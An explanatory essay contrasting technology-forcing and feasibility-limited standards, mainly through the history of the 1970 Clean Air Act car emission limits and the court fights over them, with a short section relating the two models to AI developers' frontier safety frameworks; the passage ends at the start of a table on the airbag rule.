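# Technology-Forcing and Feasibility-Limited Standards as Models for AI Safeguards

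## What is the difference between forcing technology and requiring what is feasible?

American environmental and workplace law offers two well-known models for deciding how much protection to demand when regulating a dangerous activity. A technology-forcing standard requires, by a set date, performance beyond what existing technology delivers. A feasibility-limited standard requires the most protection the regulated industry can achieve technically and afford. The leading example of technology forcing is the car emission limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. The leading feasibility-limited standards are the limits that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets on workers' exposure to toxic substances. The choice between the two kinds of standard now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI developers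 publish policies on the safeguards they will apply to their most capable models, and they can base those safeguards either on the danger or on what they are able to do.

### The two models

*State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) defines technology forcing as setting an emissions limit and a deadline while leaving the choice of technology open. Meeting the limit requires technology that is not yet in wide commercial use but has been shown, in an experiment or a pilot project, to be able to work. The 1970 car standards went further than this definition, because Congress demanded a 90 percent cut in emissions when it was unclear how car makers would achieve it. So "forcing" covers both scaling up a prototype and inventing something new.

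Los Angeles had tried the opposite approach in the 1950s. County supervisor Kenneth Hahn wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that such a rule would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". On that logic, a manufacturer without a device has no duty to install one and little reason to build one. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the 1970 act, argued that the law should establish what public health requires, even if industry had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Muskie was describing a harm-based level, which sets the required protection according to the damage to be prevented, regardless of what technology can do.

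OSHA's statute directs the agency to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health. Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, reads such language as requiring stringent standards, except that the agency need not require what is physically impossible or controls so expensive that they would close plants across the industry. These limits correspond to findings of technological and economic feasibility. A standard is technologically feasible if the means of meeting it exist or industry can develop them before the deadline. It is economically feasible if the industry as a whole can bear the cost, even if some firms cannot.

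Any emissions limit would be "feasible" if plants could comply by shutting down, so courts have taken the word to mean that production continues. The agency first identifies technologies that might reduce the hazard, then estimates how far each would reduce it and at what cost, and finally compares the cost with the industry's earnings and assets. It does not compare the cost with the value of preventing illness. Driesen points out that when a stricter limit threatens no closures, the agency cannot choose a laxer one merely to save firms money.

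### Other ways to set the level

The least demanding option is current practice, which requires every firm to do what ordinary firms already do. A best-available-technology rule requires firms to match the leaders instead. For toxic air pollution, according to the EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance*, the law requires existing large factories to perform at least as well as the top 12 percent of similar sources already do. What counts as "best" can depend on local conditions. Britain long used a standard of "best practicable means", and its first chief pollution inspector, quoted in Morag-Levine's *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards* (2024), thought it unfair to treat a manufacturer in an empty district like one in a crowded thoroughfare.

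Best-available-technology and feasibility-limited rules overlap heavily, and the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, describes them as a single method. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a rule tied to the best existing plants is limited to equipment already in use, while a feasibility finding can also cover equipment the industry could develop in time.

Cost-benefit balancing tightens a limit until the next dollar spent on precaution would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) ranks three approaches by how much risk they normally leave: cost-benefit balancing leaves the most, a feasibility standard leaves less, and a "safe-level" standard (another name for a harm-based level) leaves the least. The ranking can fail, because a feasibility standard can require a rich industry to adopt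 controls that help hardly anyone and excuse a poor one from controls that would save many lives. Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, worked through one OSHA rule and one EPA rule and concluded that feasibility analysis leads to both too little and too much regulation.

An outright ban, which permits no level of the activity, can also force technology. After US agencies banned chlorofluorocarbons from aerosol cans, industry developed other propellants and cheaper pump sprays (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*).

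A rule's strictness is separate from its form. A performance standard sets a result and lets the firm choose the method, while a design standard prescribes the method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives the example of a performance standard that requires railroads to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. A design standard would name the weedkiller to use.

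Both performance standards and design standards can force technology, as Lee and colleagues explain. A regulator can demand a result that no current product achieves, or can name an immature technology and make firms develop it until it works. The American airbag rule combined the two approaches. Its text limited the injuries to a crash-test dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour collision, but the transportation secretary had publicly made clear that he meant airbags. A design standard that names off-the-shelf equipment discourages new technology, since a firm earns little by inventing something better than the equipment the rule already accepts.

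### A worked example

Suppose that a typical plant in some industry emits 100 units of a pollutant a year. The best plant emits 40, a laboratory prototype has reached 15, and emissions of 10 or less do no harm. Residual risk, the danger that remains after firms have met a standard, is the number of units above 10 in this example. Suppose also that cuts below 60 units cost more than the harm they prevent, and that every plant could copy the best one and stay in business.

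| Rule | Limit per plant | Units above the harmless level |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 90 |
| Cost-benefit balancing | 60 | 50 |
| Best available technology | 40 | 30 |
| Feasibility-limited | 40, or as low as 15 if industry can scale up the prototype in time and afford it | 30, or as low as 5 |
| Technology-forcing, from the prototype | 15 by the deadline | 5 |
| Technology-forcing, from harm | 10 by the deadline | 0 |
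| Prohibition | 0 | 0, and the product is gone |

Only the limit in the feasibility-limited row is unstable. If the agency can show that plants could install and afford the prototype before the deadline, the limit falls to 15, the same as under the milder forcing rule. If a limit of 40 would bankrupt most of the industry, the limit rises, perhaps to 70, even though the pollutant is no less harmful.

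The table also makes the forcing rules look better than they are, because it shows emissions only after the deadline. Until then, unless there is an interim limit, plants may go on emitting 100. If the deadline for reaching 10 is ten years away, each plant emits 90 harmful units a year until then, or 900 in all. A limit of 40 that applied from the first day would allow 30 harmful units a year, so it would take thirty years to reach the same total. The forcing rule therefore results in lower total emissions only after thirty years, or later if the deadline slips.

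Real hazards seldom have a clear cutoff between safe and harmful. For many cancer-causing chemicals, nobody has established a safe level of exposure. The Center for Progressive Reform cites this as one reason Congress replaced harm-based limits on hazardous air pollutants with technology-based ones in 1990. Keating explains that the EPA must still check the remaining cancer risk once the technology-based rules have been in force for some years, and must regulate further if the most exposed person faces a lifetime risk above one in a million.

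### Four questions for classifying a rule

The name on a rule is a poor guide to which model it follows. Four questions work better:

1. Does harm or capability fix the level?
2. Who must prove that industry cannot meet it?
3. Who decides?
4. Does failure lead to a stop, a delay or a lower standard?

A pure technology-forcing rule bases its standard on the harm to be prevented. Industry must prove to someone outside the industry that meeting the standard is impossible. If that proof fails and the deadline passes without compliance, the activity must stop. A pure feasibility-limited rule bases its standard on what firms can achieve. The regulator must prove that firms can meet it, and if the regulator can't, the standard is lowered.

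Who has to prove feasibility can decide the outcome of a dispute. Firms know more about their own technology than any agency does, and some early court decisions suggested that they should therefore have to disprove an agency's claim of feasibility. Courts generally put the burden on agencies instead. Driesen concludes that by making agencies prove that technology is available, judges largely blocked rules that depended on significant innovation, even under statutes the same judges described as technology-forcing. A dispute over a zinc mine in Alaska shows what happens when the burden shifts. The mining company, Cominco, withheld its financial data, so the state could not tell whether strict pollution controls would hurt the mine, but it approved laxer ones anyway. The Supreme Court agreed that the EPA could reject the laxer controls because, without that data, nothing in the record showed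 that the strict ones were unaffordable.

A legislature, an agency, a court or the regulated firm could decide what is feasible, and each has different reasons to believe a claim that something cannot be done. Congress wrote the 1970 car emissions targets into law, while OSHA sets workplace exposure limits itself, subject to review by judges.

Some laws allow shutdowns for noncompliance. In *Union Electric v. EPA*, the Supreme Court upheld a provision that let a state shut down a polluter for missing a limit that no commercially feasible technology could yet meet (Equitable Growth, 2016). Other laws contain an escape clause, which delays or relaxes a standard when someone proves that specified conditions are met. A strict limit with a generous escape clause may require less in practice than a modest limit without one.

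### Why real laws mix the models

The two models are the ends of a range, and actual statutes fall at various points along it. OSHA's law is the standard example of a feasibility limit, yet a federal appeals court called it technology-forcing. In the passage, which Keating quotes, Judge J. Skelly Wright held that OSHA could require exposure levels "never attained anywhere" if it had substantial evidence that companies acting vigorously and in good faith could develop the technology. Conversely, the National Research Council counts a 1990 provision on off-road engines as technology-forcing, although the provision requires only the greatest emissions reduction "achievable" with technology that will be available and makes the EPA consider cost.

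The terms have never been used consistently. In the late 1970s an article from Resources for the Future, a research institute, applied "technology-forcing" to laws that required the best available technology within an economic limit, which is much closer to the feasibility model. The line between feasibility and cost-benefit balancing is also blurred. *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards* (McCubbin 2006) examines more than 100 EPA regulations and argues that the agency weighs costs against reductions in risk when it picks the "best" technology, regardless of what courts assume. The two models differ most clearly when the industry cannot meet the required level, because a forcing rule makes the industry change or stop, while a feasibility limit lowers the requirement to what the industry can achieve.

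### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks from its most capable AI models and applying safeguards. The research organisation METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, nine of which use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Safeguards protect against misuse of a model, theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or harmful behaviour by the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an "if-then" arrangement in which a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must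 judge whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the four questions, this pledge looks close to technology-forcing because it sets a level based on harm and requires companies to stop if they cannot meet it, though the trigger is the arrival of a dangerous capability instead of a calendar deadline. This is an interpretation, since the pledge mentions neither model. Unlike car makers in 1970, the companies define the thresholds and judge their own compliance. Compliance is also hard to judge because a regulator has to predict how well safeguards will perform against rare catastrophes and cannot measure it directly, as Coglianese and colleagues note of nuclear accidents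 and oil spills. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments. One of them, Anthropic, revised its framework in 2026 and moved from safeguards it required of itself towards safeguards it considered achievable.

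## How did the Clean Air Act push car makers beyond existing technology?

Before 1970, American law required car makers to install pollution controls only after someone had shown that the controls worked. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress instead set emissions limits and a deadline, and left the industry to work out how to meet them. The industry missed the deadline. After a court case, three suspensions by the EPA and two rounds of amendments, the original targets for two pollutants had been delayed but kept, and the target for a third had been dropped.

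### Rules that waited for a device

California regulated car emissions first. Its Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board tested emission-control devices, and once the board had approved some, state law required controls on new cars. Los Angeles County's lawyers had followed the same logic in the 1950s.

The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a volume of hearings, includes a confidential Justice Department memorandum on what happened under the California rule. In July 1963 the board's officials visited Detroit and heard that a solution was probably seven to ten years away. In March 1964 the car makers' trade association announced that it would aim for the 1967 models. The board then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls mandatory on 1966 models. The car companies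 bought none of these devices and put their own systems on the 1966 cars, years earlier than the board's officials had been told to expect. A board member later testified that the board had been unhappy with the four devices but had approved them to make the industry use its own.

So a rule that follows technology can still push an industry, but only if someone outside it has already built something the regulator can approve.

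Federal law had the same weakness. In the *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act* of 1965, the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to set national standards while "giving appropriate consideration to technological feasibility and economic costs". A 1967 act kept this approach. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the central case in this history, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described both laws as authorizing limits in line with existing technological feasibility. In 1967 the secretary himself told a Senate subcommittee that the state of the art had "tended to meander along" until some regulation "gave it a good pull".

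The industry was also suspected of holding back the technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The companies had shared their patents on such controls since 1955. The department's lawyers reasoned that, because of this arrangement, no company had to fear that a competitor would invent an effective device, keep it exclusive and then see the government require it. In December 1963 a Ford engineering executive had told an inventor's employee that if General Motors and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, "we can do nothing and be competitive".

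But the same lawyers did not think they could prove that the companies had boycotted outside inventors. The companies settled before trial, in October 1969, without admitting anything. They agreed to leave the patent pool and to license the pooled patents free of charge to anyone who asked. They also agreed that for at least ten years they would stop filing joint statements with regulators about whether they could meet a standard, unless the agency gave permission.

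That last term addresses a basic problem with feasibility rules. If a regulator can require only what is feasible, companies that agree on what to call feasible can more or less write their own standard. John Caplan, a General Motors manager, had conceded when he reviewed Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* for a colleague that Nader was right about the industry presenting a common position on air pollution.

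By 1970 the politics had changed too. In White House polling, the public ranked the environment behind only the Vietnam War and the economy among its concerns, according to Daniels, Follett and Davis in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*. President Nixon asked Congress for a stronger law, and Senator Muskie, who had presidential ambitions, pushed for an even stricter one. The car makers had already agreed at the White House to meet clean-car goals by 1980, but Congress moved the deadline up to 1975.

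### The statute, step by step

The U.S. Congress required new cars, starting with the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 standards allowed. Starting in 1976, new cars also had to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars actually emitted.

The EPA had 180 days to turn the percentages into limits. In June 1971 it set them at 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide. A car with no controls emitted about 8.7 and 87 grams, so the new limits were roughly 95 percent lower.

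Congress itself set these limits for the three main pollutants, so the EPA had no say in how strict they would be. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress gave the agency a general power to regulate harmful car emissions, but told it to allow enough time for the technology to develop and to consider the cost.

A car also had to keep meeting the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. This durability rule was the hard part. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system with a chemically active coating that burns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Converters worked well when new, but heat could melt them, and the lead that refiners then added to most gasoline settled on the coating and stopped it working.

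To enforce the standards, the EPA tested prototypes, or had the manufacturer test them, and issued a certificate for each model that passed. Selling a car without a certificate was illegal and carried a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle, or up to $1 billion for 100,000 cars.

Congress then added an escape clause. From January 1972 a manufacturer could ask for a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits. The EPA's administrator had 60 days to decide, and could say yes only after finding all of the following:

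1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. All good-faith efforts had been made to meet the limits.
3. The manufacturer had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
4. A study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with any other information the administrator had, did not indicate that the technology was available.

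The Academy, a body of leading scientists that advises the government, was involved so that the EPA and Congress would not rely on the industry to judge what was possible. It was to report twice a year, and the EPA could compel companies to supply the information the Academy needed.

An administrator who granted a suspension also had to set interim limits requiring the greatest degree of control achievable with available technology, taking cost into account. These limits were in effect a feasibility-limited standard. Congress limited any suspension to one year, after which the technology-forcing standard would apply again.

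The 90 percent figure was meant to protect health, but the science was too thin for anyone to defend the exact number. In a Senate debate in the Congressional Record (1973), Muskie called the limits "health-related standards" and denied that Congress had chosen them arbitrarily. But in a *Science* article that Muskie put into the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), the journalist Constance Holden wrote that no one knew whether the final limits were the right ones.

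### One car out of 500

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972. International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within weeks. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, held almost three weeks of hearings and turned all five down on May 12. The four American companies took him to court.

The D.C. Circuit had data on 500 test vehicles. Car makers had tested 384 of them, and makers of catalysts and other control devices had tested the other 116. Only one car, Chrysler's number 333, had met both limits, but not unless one ignored some high readings that the EPA blamed on engine malfunctions. That car had not been driven the full 50,000 miles, and neither had any car with a complete 1975 control system.

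Ruckelshaus did not dispute any of this. He argued that the raw results were a poor guide to what the companies could achieve by 1975, because the tests used different procedures, fuels and equipment, often without explanation. So his staff adjusted them. They raised the readings to allow for traces of lead in the fuel and for the gap between a hand-built prototype and a production car. They lowered the readings where a company had been cutting nitrogen oxides further than the 1975 rules required, which tended to increase the other two pollutants. They lowered them again on the assumption that owners would replace the converter once in 50,000 miles. Finally they projected each car's emissions forward with a formula:

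emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Much depended on the last term, the deterioration factor. For Ford's cars the EPA used average factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which implied that the cars would get cleaner as they aged. The Academy had used 2.5. With the EPA's factor, a car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles and pass easily. With the Academy's factor, the same car would emit 0.75 grams per mile, nearly twice the limit. The EPA never explained why there should be no deterioration.

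General Motors had hardly tested the type of converter the EPA considered best, so the agency took the emissions of a General Motors car without a converter and calculated what they would be with one, using efficiency figures mostly from Fords. The prediction that all three big companies could comply therefore rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one General Motors car with a hypothetical converter. The EPA's lawyers argued that a single working light bulb is enough to prove the principle of the light bulb, but the judges replied that they had not yet seen one work.

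In January 1972 the Academy reported that the technology to meet the 1975 limits "is not available at this time". But it also thought that the larger manufacturers might produce qualifying cars if the rules allowed for converter replacement, averaging emissions across production cars and suitable fuel. Ruckelshaus said that his findings were consistent with the Academy's. The court thought that he had to give reasons if he changed the Academy's assumptions to reach a different conclusion.

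### What the court decided

The court rejected several of the companies' arguments. It disagreed that "available" meant available on the day they applied, because engineers could keep improving a system during the two years before production, and the EPA could predict how far the technology would advance by then. The court also held that the companies had no right to keep selling every model. A narrower choice of engines was acceptable if cleaner cars could meet basic demand, and the preferences of "hot rodders" did not outweigh clean air.

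The car companies won on the burden of proof. Congress required the applicant to establish that technology was not available. The court held that the companies had done so, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, by submitting test results from real cars that failed. The EPA was relying on a prediction to overcome those results, so it had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. It failed to do so because it left too many assumptions unexplained and gave no estimate of the margin of error.

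The judges reached this view partly by asking which mistake would be worse. If the EPA granted a suspension and the technology turned out to be ready, the country would have dirtier cars for one model year. The Academy expected the effect on total emissions to be small, since 1974 cars already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If the EPA refused and the technology was not ready, the law would in theory shut down an industry that about one in seven American jobs depended on.

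George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had weighed the same two mistakes and reached the opposite conclusion. He said that if the agency mistakenly refused a suspension, the companies could apply again and the agency could grant it, but that a mistaken suspension could not be corrected because by then everyone would have relied on it.

In answer to Allen, the court agreed that the government would relent, and said that the power to close the industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised". But it worried that relenting late would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford tooled up to meet the strict limits and General Motors could not, the EPA would probably relax the standard to whatever General Motors could manage, and Ford would be left selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rival's. Companies that expect the government to back down therefore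 have a reason to lag. The court also worried that buyers who disliked the 1975 cars would hold on to older and dirtier ones.

On this reasoning, the court concluded that a wrong refusal was riskier than a wrong suspension. It still did not order a suspension, because Ruckelshaus had never ruled on the public interest or on the companies' good faith. In February 1973 it sent the case back to him with 60 days to decide, and suggested interim limits as a compromise. It also warned that its view of a one-year suspension did not support any further suspensions, since Congress had set an absolute standard for 1976.

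Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but not with how the court reached it. He said he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations, deterioration factor adjustments, and the like" to judge the EPA's method, and he doubted that his colleagues should be judging it either. He would have sent the case back so that the companies could challenge the method before the agency.

The decision made the escape clause much easier to use. A company could now meet its burden with evidence that its own prototypes failed, even though it chose which prototypes to build. Driesen observes that judges tend to make agencies prove feasibility, and that was true here even though Congress had explicitly put the burden on the industry. In fairness to the court, Congress had separately guarded against companies that did not try by requiring good faith, and that requirement was tested two months later.

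### The suspension of April 1973

Test results had improved by the time Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973. General Motors had finished 50,000-mile runs with six cars from its latest test fleet. Three of them met the 1975 limits at the end, and two more came close.

The EPA's staff revised their method to answer the court's criticisms. They stopped relying on a single best car, analyzed each type of engine separately and ran a quarter of a million simulated calculations, keeping only the predictions they could make with 95 percent confidence. They predicted that General Motors could meet the limits with at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford with 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester with 26 percent, and Chrysler with none. The industry as a whole could meet them with at least 66 percent of its sales, which Ruckelshaus did not think would satisfy basic demand.

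But the difficulty of mass production decided the matter for him. The industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year, and nobody had experience mass-producing them or fitting them on an assembly line. He was inclined to discount the car makers' warnings because they had an obvious interest in delay. But two manufacturers of converter parts gave the same warning, one in the strongest terms and the other more mildly, and he gave their evidence weight because both stood to lose money from a postponement.

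On April 11, 1973, he suspended the 1975 limits and replaced them with two interim levels. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, could emit no more than 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 9.0 of carbon monoxide, which he judged no ordinary engine could meet without a converter. Elsewhere the limits were 1.5 and 15, which most models could meet without converters. Every company would therefore have to build converters for part of its range and learn to make them before the full standard took effect in 1976. The interim limits were still about half of what the 1974 standards allowed.

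Chrysler's good faith was also in question. In each year since the act passed, it had spent between a sixth and a tenth of what Ford and General Motors spent on emission control, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it passed over Engelhard, whose converters had done best in Chrysler's own road tests, and signed with a company whose converter it had never tried on a car. Ruckelshaus found that price was a dominant influence on the choice, which saved about $5 a car.

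He nevertheless found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the requirement. His decisive reason, stated in the decision that the Senate Committee on Public Works printed, was that the opposite finding could force the company to close in 1975 and put large numbers of blameless employees out of work. He did not believe that Congress wanted a finding of bad faith without a very high degree of certainty. The penalty was so large that he would not impose it without near-proof, and a company that tried less hard than its rivals got the same extra year as they did.

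### How the deadline kept moving

In July 1973 the EPA also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for a year, moving it to 1977, and set an interim limit of 2.0 grams per mile for 1976. The oil crisis began that autumn, and fuel economy joined clean air as a national goal. In December 1973 the Senate debated a bill to keep the interim limits for another year, through 1976, with 0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile still the targets for 1977. Senator William Scott of Virginia wanted two years instead of one, so that the companies could design a cleaner engine rather than rely on an add-on device. Senator James Buckley of New York replied that a longer break would weaken the companies' incentive. He said the committee had seen breakthroughs that nobody in the industry had predicted six months earlier.

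He had a good example. In 1973, Holden reported, General Motors had called converters on its 1975 models really out of the question. By early 1975 it had them on 85 percent of its cars and was pleased with the fuel savings. (What the act did for invention and for the air more broadly is a larger subject.)

Congress adopted the one-year extension in 1974 and moved the nitrogen oxide target to 1978. In March 1975 Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, granted another one-year suspension, which moved the other two targets to 1978 as well. The industry made much the same argument in 1975 as it had made successfully in 1973. It said one more year would make little difference to the air, while strict limits could eliminate jobs and end some model lines. But this argument is about equally good every year. Although the court had said that its reasoning covered a single suspension, nothing in that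 reasoning limited it to one.

Train also asked Congress for softer limits over the following years, and in June President Ford went further, proposing to hold the interim limits through 1981. Frank Zarb, the federal energy administrator, said the plan would still achieve almost all of the country's environmental objectives. When a reporter asked whether he would add that it would do so at a later date, Zarb agreed to add it (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975).

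Congress did not pass Ford's plan. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-95* (1977) settled the question on August 7, 1977, when the 1978 models were about to go into production and would otherwise have faced the original limits. The table shows the law after each decision, with limits in grams per mile and dates in model years.

| Decision | Interim national limits (hydrocarbons / carbon monoxide / nitrogen oxides) | Hydrocarbons at 0.41 | Carbon monoxide at 3.4 | Final nitrogen oxide limit |
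|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970: Clean Air Act | None | 1975 | 1975 | 0.4 in 1976 |
| April 1973: first EPA suspension (hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide) | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 for 1975 | 1976 | 1976 | 0.4 in 1976 |
| July 1973: second EPA suspension (nitrogen oxides) | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 for 1975, then 0.41 / 3.4 / 2.0 for 1976 | 1976 | 1976 | 0.4 in 1977 |
| 1974: extension by Congress | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 for 1976 | 1977 | 1977 | 0.4 in 1978 |
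| March 1975: third EPA suspension (hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide) | 1.5 / 15 / 2.0 for 1977 | 1978 | 1978 | 0.4 in 1978 |
| August 1977: amendments | 1.5 / 15 / 2.0 through 1979, then 0.41 / 7.0 / 2.0 for 1980 | 1980 | 1981 | 1.0 in 1981 |

For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, each change in the table postponed the deadline without changing the limit itself. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late, both at the levels that followed from the 1970 act. Throughout the delays, a company planning its next engine knew what limits it would eventually have to meet, and it had to meet interim limits until then.

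Delay still meant more pollution, because owners replaced only about a tenth of the cars on the road each year, and each model year built to a looser limit went on polluting for about a decade. Other people also had to make up the difference. Train calculated in 1973 that if the interim limits stayed in place for 1976 and 1977, Washington, D.C., would have to cut driving by a further 11 percent to meet its 1977 health standards, on top of a 13 percent cut already required. Robert Low, who ran New York City's environmental agency, complained of a "double standard" under which cities had to keep to their timetables while car makers got repeated delays.

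Congress abandoned the original nitrogen oxide target, raising the limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0 and giving the industry until 1981 to meet it. Muskie had told the Senate in December 1973 that the industry had shown it could meet the other two limits, and that nitrogen oxides were the only case in which it doubted its ability to develop the technology.

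## What did technology-forcing rules achieve, and where did they fail?

Car makers missed the deadlines that Congress set in 1970, but by 1981 they were selling cars that met its limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. In the same years they also faced a forcing rule that required airbags or another form of automatic crash protection. Airbags did not become compulsory until the 1990s. The contrast between the two rules is probably the best evidence available on why forcing only sometimes works.

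### What happened to the cars

The converters of 1975 were oxidation catalysts. Around 1980 the industry moved to three-way catalysts, which break down nitrogen oxides as well as carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A three-way catalyst works only if the engine mixes air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion, so car makers added an exhaust sensor and a small computer that keeps correcting the mixture. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that by about 2000 every new car had controls that could cut all three pollutants by more than 95 percent.

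The standards that followed Congress's 1990 amendments restored the abandoned nitrogen oxide target of 0.4 grams per mile. The limit began to apply in 1994, eighteen years later than originally planned.

Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the 1970 requirements "could prevent continued production of automobiles" and do "irreparable damage to the American economy". The EPA later estimated that the 90 percent cut cost about $746 a car, and that the 1994 standards added about $97. Access Magazine attributes between a fifth and a third of the rise in car prices from 1967 to 2001 to government regulation as a whole. It adds that nearly every study values the health and safety benefits above even the higher cost estimate of $4,000 a car.

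But Iacocca was talking about a 1975 deadline, which the government never enforced. The industry met the limits in 1980 and 1981 without ruin, but that doesn't prove it could have met them in 1975.

Cleaner cars probably would not have come soon without regulation. Car makers preferred to adjust their engines, and they accepted catalytic converters only when the limits became too strict for adjustments alone. In 1977 Henry Ford II, Ford's chairman, said on television that the country would not have had emission control without a federal law, a remark reprinted in an article from the Cato Institute. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, a history written for Equitable Growth, concludes that regulation forced the companies to begin and that the work then gained a momentum of its own. Engineers who had installed computers to control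 emissions later used them to improve combustion generally.

### Counting patents

Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much the law stimulated invention. They collected 2,098 granted US patents on car emission control that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They searched the relevant patent classes, and also searched patent abstracts for combinations of seven words, such as "catalysts" and "exhausts". They then read the results to remove irrelevant patents, such as those on catalysts for power stations. They dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the time of invention than the grant date.

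The raw count roughly tracked changes in the law. It climbed in the early 1970s, began to fall in the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. It rose again as California, and then Congress, tightened the limits.

A statistical test needs a number for how strict the law was each year. Lee and colleagues used the estimated cost of the emission-control equipment on a new car, on the reasoning that stricter limits demand more expensive devices. Their model predicts patents from the previous year's cost, or from an average of the previous three years:

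expected patents = exp(a + b × earlier device cost + controls)

The exponential keeps the prediction above zero, and negative binomial regression is a standard method for counts. The controls include the total number of car patents, so that a general boom in car invention is not mistaken for an effect of the law. Some versions also give each of the fifteen largest patent holders its own baseline. Most importantly, b can take a different value in each of seven periods, because a single value would average in the 1980s, when Congress added no new limits.

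The estimate of b was positive and statistically significant only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two toughest laws. It was 0.061 in the earlier period and 0.003 in the later one, so an extra unit of cost was associated with about 6 percent more patents in the early 1970s and 0.3 percent more in the early 1990s.

For 1978–81 the estimate was slightly negative. Lee and colleagues connect this with the 1977 amendments, which postponed the deadlines. The postponement may have contributed, but patenting had been falling since about 1975, so a delay passed in August 1977 can't have started the decline. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the industry had already developed the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and doubted only that it could perfect the device in time. If so, patents fell partly because the main invention already existed.

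The regression is weaker evidence than the timing of the patents. The researchers assumed that device costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, so with a one-year lag, patents from 1971, 1972 and 1973 are all matched with the same cost. That leaves very little variation in cost from which to estimate an effect, yet this is the period where they found the largest one. In a companion paper that used a single coefficient b for the whole span, Lee and colleagues found no significant link between device costs and emission patents. They argued that the quiet 1980s had diluted the effect, and pointed instead to the years of unusually high patenting, which do cluster around the two laws.

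Cost is also an awkward measure of strictness because it depends on invention. If someone had found a very cheap way to meet a very strict limit, the law would have counted as lax. Patents are a rough guide to progress, as the researchers acknowledge, since firms don't patent everything and a trivial patent counts as much as one for the three-way catalyst.

The studies are more informative about who did the inventing. Car makers and their suppliers both responded, and suppliers held more than half of the patents. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010), which adds interviews and engineering papers to the patent data, finds that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that car makers gradually took the lead afterwards. Suppliers' abilities therefore mattered as well as those of the regulated car makers, and at first perhaps mattered more.

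Lee and colleagues also tested the business scholar Michael Porter's claim that strict rules can make a country's own firms more competitive. American firms out-innovated foreign ones under the 1970 law, but Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) call this lead temporary in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, the published version of the study. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had funded the extra work by cutting other research.

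### The airbag rule

A passive restraint protects people in a crash without their having to do anything. In 1970 only about a quarter to 30 percent of American motorists wore seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, therefore required passive restraints in front seats from July 1973. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's decision on the rule, counted about 60 official notices in its history. These were the main turns:

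| Year | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
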